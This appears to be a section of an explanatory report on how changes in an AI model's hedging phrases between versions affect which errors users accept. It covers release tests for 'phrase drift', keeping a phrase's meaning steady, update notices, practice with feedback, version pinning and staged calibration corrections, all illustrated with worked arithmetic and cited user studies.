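Developers who wait for complaints will hear mostly about needless hedges, so they have to look for the errors that users accepted. They can do this before release by asking the old and new versions the same questions. They can also try to keep the hedging style steady, tell users what has changed, help them practise with the new version, or let them keep the old one for longer. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on hedging, so the case for them rests mainly on related experiments and arithmetic.

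### Testing each phrase before release

A change that matters to a particular user may not show up in overall accuracy. Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a commercial AI service that gets worse on historic photos, which fill a newspaper's archives. They add that earlier studies of updates to such services covered only simple tasks and global measurements.

For hedging, the groups to compare are the phrases. A developer can sort each version's answers by phrase, counting plain statements as a phrase of their own, and find how often each group is right. As an illustration, call the average change "phrase drift":

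$$D = \sum_{k} s_k\,\bigl|a_k^{\text{new}} - a_k^{\text{old}}\bigr|$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of the new version's answers that use phrase $k$, and $a_k$ is the accuracy of the answers with that phrase. The formula resembles Li and Steyvers' measure of how well people understand an AI, but it uses the old version's accuracy in place of people's beliefs. It therefore describes a user who had learned the old version perfectly and hasn't yet adjusted to the new one.

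In the invented assistant's bolder version, the accuracy of plain answers falls from 95% to 90%, and the accuracy of hedged answers falls from 57.5% to 40%. Since 90% of its answers are plain, the drift, which is the weighted average of these changes, is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 17.5, or 6.25 points. The cautious version's drift is 16.25 points, mostly because its hedged answers have become much more accurate.

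A developer who chose the version with less drift would release the bolder one, which triples the errors the user accepts. Drift is the same size whether a phrase has become more or less reliable. Keeping the signs would help, giving −6.25 and +16.25, but opposite changes in two phrases could then cancel out. Drift also leaves out the growth in plain answers. Even if these had stayed 95% accurate, 90 of them would contain 4.5 errors, compared with 3 in the original 60. A release test therefore has to measure the share of plain answers, the errors a typical user would accept and the answers she would check, as well as the drift.

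Developers need to count separately any phrases that the old version never used, because there is no earlier accuracy to compare them with. If developers left these phrases out, an update that replaced every "I think" with "it's not clear" could appear to have changed nothing.

The test also needs many questions. If a developer ran the old version on two separate samples of 100 questions, chance alone would produce a drift of about 5.4 points between them, almost as much as the bolder version's drift. With 1,000 questions in each sample, that falls to about 1.7 points. Phrases the model rarely uses require even more questions. The bolder version hedges on one answer in ten, so measuring the accuracy of its hedged answers to within five points takes about 3,700 questions.

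Marking the answers can introduce errors as large as the change being measured. Meyer and colleagues checked their automatic marking by hand and found that it had rejected correct answers, such as "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". Correcting these mistakes raised the two models' accuracy by three and four points. In a separate test on biographies, they had a language model check claims against Wikipedia, then overturned its verdict on 15 of the 20 claims it had marked as contradicted. Marking both versions the same way removes some of this error, but not if the new version words its answers differently.

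Existing tools cover only part of this test. Microsoft's open-source Backward Compatibility ML library helps developers compare versions and, like Bansal and colleagues' retraining penalty, discourages new errors. However, its *Project Overview* defines compatibility by what the model recommends.

### Keeping a phrase's meaning steady

A developer could instead aim for zero drift, so that claims made with a given hedging phrase are as likely to be right after the update as before, ideally in every subject and language.

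This doesn't mean hedging equally often. Suppose the invented assistant improves from 80% to 85% accuracy, while its plain statements stay 95% accurate and its hedged answers 57.5% accurate. The share of hedged answers, $h$, must then satisfy

$$0.575h + 0.95(1-h) = 0.85$$

which gives about 27%, down from 40%. The table compares this "steady" version with the others for a user who still checks only hedged answers.

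| Version | Phrase drift (points) | Errors accepted per 100 answers | Answers checked | Minutes lost, if an accepted error costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | – | 3 | 40 | 61 |
| Bolder | 6.25 | 9 | 10 | 73 |
| Cautious | 16.25 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Steady | 0 | 3.7 | 27 | 52 |

Only the steady version saves her time without requiring her to learn anything. She still accepts slightly more errors than before, because she sees more plain answers. If she lost more than 20 minutes to each accepted error, she would have been better off with the old version.

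Developers could keep hedging consistent across updates by choosing each phrase with a fixed rule based on the model's confidence, like the thresholds that Steyvers and colleagues simulated. But an update can change how accurate the model's answers are at a given confidence level. Even if both versions are well calibrated, answers hedged with a phrase that covers 50% to 75% confidence might average 55% accuracy before the update and 70% after it. Narrower bands would limit this change, but they would require more phrases, and readers already disagree about what familiar phrases mean.

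Differences between subjects are a bigger obstacle. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a phrase varied between sets of questions, and CALIBER's training worked much better in mathematics than on obscure facts. A phrase can therefore keep its average accuracy while changing its meaning for almost everyone. Suppose answers with "I think" are right 80% of the time in mathematics and 50% in history, and an update makes both 65%. A test with equal numbers of each would show zero drift, because the phrase is 65% accurate overall before and after. But accuracy falls from 74% to 65% for a user whose hedged answers are four-fifths mathematics, and rises from 56% to 65% for a user with the opposite mix.

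Testing each subject separately would reveal this, but testing ten subjects takes roughly ten times as many questions, and the developer has to repeat the work for every version. Meyer and colleagues limited their conclusions about numerical confidence to the versions they tested, and the same caution applies to phrases. A developer can promise that "I think" will keep its meaning only if it measures that meaning in each new version.

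### Telling users what changed

When hedging has to change, an update notice can help users relearn, but they may take "updated" to mean "improved".

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge whether an AI had correctly identified animals or shapes. Half of the items were familiar, such as cats and circles, so participants could check the AI's answers themselves. The rest were obscure animals or invented shapes. The AI was right 80% of the time for ten trials, 20% for the next ten, and 80% for the last ten. Before the last ten, some participants read that the AI's underlying model had been updated. Others read an apology, a denial or a promise to improve, and the rest received no message.

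The AI then performed identically for everyone, but people who had read about a model update trusted it most. Their trust was about 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of people who had read nothing, and higher than it had been before the AI performed poorly. One participant "assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements".

The assumption was correct in this experiment. Pareek and colleagues didn't test the message before a period in which the AI kept performing badly or got worse, when extra trust would do harm. Their message was also more persuasive than an ordinary release note. It began by acknowledging that the participant's trust had fallen and ended by expressing hope that the AI would regain it.

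A visible change may have a similar effect even without such an appeal. In Wang and Yin's study, all participants received the same advice. Among those who had understood the old AI best, people who thought the explanations had changed more tended to rate the new AI as more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect this is because people are used to companies advertising new products as better.

Showing people examples can correct this assumption, but the choice of example matters. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people train a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then offered a replacement that matched their corrections better but sometimes performed worse overall. The researchers warned participants that updates could do harm. They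 analysed results from 280 people in four groups.

One group read only that the agent had been updated, and had to accept the new version. The other three groups saw the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the agents on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the agents' scores differed most.

When the new agent was worse on average across 18 boards, people who had seen it on the board they had corrected rejected it only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who had seen it on the board with the biggest difference between the old and new agents. This is direct evidence that people often accept a harmful update, even after a warning and a demonstration. A familiar example can mislead them because the agent may have improved only there.

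People didn't recognise which demonstration had helped them more. Overall satisfaction was about the same, and those who saw the familiar board rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A company that asks users which kind of update notice they prefer might therefore choose the less useful one.

The experiment doesn't show how well a bare notice works, because people in that group had no choice to make. Balls and lava are also a long way from hedged sentences. Still, a developer could borrow the method by finding questions where the two versions' wording differs most. For the bolder version, a good example would be a wrong answer that used to begin with "I think" and now doesn't. Extreme examples can make a change seem more common than it is, so the notice should include rates as well:

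> The assistant now writes "I think" in 10% of its answers, down from 40%. Answers without the phrase are wrong about 10% of the time, up from 5%.

Mohanty and colleagues also argue that notifying users of an update isn't enough, and suggest describing its practical effects. The main objection to such a notice is commercial, since few companies will want to announce that their models' unhedged statements have become less reliable. A company that picks its own examples can also pick flattering ones, and any averages in the notice may be wrong for a user who asks mostly about one subject.

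### Practice with feedback

A developer could also let users practise on questions with known answers. They would see an answer in the new style, decide whether to accept or check it, and find out at once whether it was right. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct a consistently biased AI this way, though they had no old habits to unlearn.

Practice questions are hard to choose. The bolder version's plain statements are wrong 10% of the time, so a typical set of ten has a 35% chance of containing no errors. If the developer made half of them wrong to teach users faster, users would learn that plain statements are wrong half the time. Practice is most useful where wording still helps users tell good answers from bad ones. Practice with the bolder version's plain statements can only teach users how often those statements are wrong, which the developer can state in one sentence of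 the notice.

Feedback during ordinary use might reach more people. A provider could check a random sample of unhedged answers, which users rarely check, and show users the results. It could also combine the checks from thousands of users and publish an error rate within days.

Some researchers are trying to detect overtrust as it happens. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates both the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and intervenes when the two are too far apart. In fifteen test sessions, corrections were used on overtrusting users in six cases, and the gap narrowed in all six. The sample is tiny, and the gap also narrows if the system's estimate of its own trustworthiness rises, so the result doesn't show that anyone learned to trust it less.

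### Version pinning and overlap periods

Version pinning means choosing a dated version of a model and staying on it until the provider retires it. Developers who use a model through an API can usually do this. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promise different amounts of warning before retirement:

| Models | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models | 6 months | GPT-5: notice 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December 2026 |
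| OpenAI, chat and other specialised variants | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: notice 1 October 2026, shutdown 1 April 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | – |
| Anthropic, public models | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice 30 September 2026, retirement 30 November 2026 |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. It also lists only three months between notice and shutdown for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without explaining why. Anthropic gives an earliest retirement date for each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027.

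Users of the companies' own chat apps are the least able to test a new version, and they also get much less time to get used to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about two weeks after the announcement reported in *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), but will keep it in the API until 14 January 2027. Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* gives 15 May 2026 as the date Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the menu in Anthropic's chat app, six and a half months before it left the API.

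Pinning also only postpones the problem. A developer who stays on one version until it is retired may skip several others and get all their changes in hedging at once. A pinned model's behaviour can also change when other parts of the system do. Anthropic's October 2026 API version removed the settings that control how much a model's answers vary, so a developer who adopts it can get slightly different behaviour from the same model.

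An overlap period, when users can choose between the old and new versions, is most valuable to those who use it for testing. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. Developers could also compare how often answers containing each hedging phrase are correct. Users learn much less from comparing versions without known answers, as the contradictory theories in Mohanty and colleagues' diary study suggest.

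Keeping old and new models available at the same time is expensive for the provider too. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that this forces people who value a particular model to switch and prevents researchers from making comparisons. It hopes to make past models available again at some point.

### When better calibration is worth the disruption

Every remedy that protects users' habits can also preserve a bad hedging style. The assistant described earlier overstates its confidence by 20 points. A long-standing user has learned to subtract 20, but a newcomer hasn't. When the assistant states 60% confidence in answers that are right only 40% of the time, the newcomer may well accept them. Keeping the old style spares the experienced user some unnecessary checks but leaves the newcomer prone to these errors. Many long-standing users may never have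 learned to subtract anything, in which case keeping the old style doesn't help them either.

Whether a change is worthwhile for an experienced user depends on how long she can enjoy the new style after learning it. Suppose she loses $c_0$ minutes per hundred answers with the old version, $c_1$ with the new one until she has relearned, and $c_2$ afterwards. If relearning takes $L$ answers and she then sees another $N$ before the next update, she comes out ahead when

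$$N(c_0 - c_2) > L(c_1 - c_0)$$

With the cautious version, if each error wastes three minutes, the three figures are 49, 70 and 45 minutes. She loses 21 minutes per hundred answers while relearning and gains only 4 afterwards, so $N$ must be more than five times $L$. If she needs 200 answers to relearn and asks 20 questions a day, she recovers the lost time after about two months. DeepSeek's documented changes came more often than that. Frequent small changes in style can therefore take more of users' time than they save, even if each change is an improvement once users have learned it.

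The case for changing how a model hedges is strongest when the old style hides serious errors, when many users are new, and when the developer plans to keep the new style for a long time. Good calibration makes a style easier to keep. If answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time in both the old and new versions, users can read "80%" the same way after the update, whatever else has changed. In principle, stability and calibration conflict only once, when the developer corrects the old style. In practice, a model may be well calibrated in one subject but not in another, and correcting this in the next update can bring the conflict back.

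A developer could also make the correction in stages. If an update cuts the overconfident assistant's stated confidence in its stronger answers from 90% to the correct 70% at once, the experienced user still subtracts 20 points. She then expects only 50% of those answers to be right, which is below her cut-off of 60%, so she starts checking them. If the first update lowers the stated confidence only to 85%, she expects 65% and still accepts them. Once she has learned to subtract 15 points, the next update can lower it to 80%, and she again expects 65%. After four such steps the assistant is well calibrated, and her expectation has never fallen below her cut-off.

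Li and Steyvers' equations imply that introducing the change in stages wouldn't reduce the total amount of misreading. If the gap between expectation and reality shrinks by a fixed share with each answer, four gaps of 5 points add up to about as much as one gap of 20. But a small gap is less likely to change what the user does. This benefit depends on users relearning between stages, and nobody seems to have compared staged and sudden changes in an experiment. A user who gets no feedback will still be subtracting 20 points from the model's stated confidence after the last stage. Small changes are also harder to notice, so developers would need to announce each one.

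During a gradual correction, new users would still see overstated confidence. A provider could avoid this by giving new accounts the corrected style immediately and moving existing users over gradually, though two colleagues might then get the same answer expressed with different levels of confidence. Where accepting a wrong answer could injure someone, as with a drug dose, the delay is hard to justify, and a sudden correction with a clear warning is safer.
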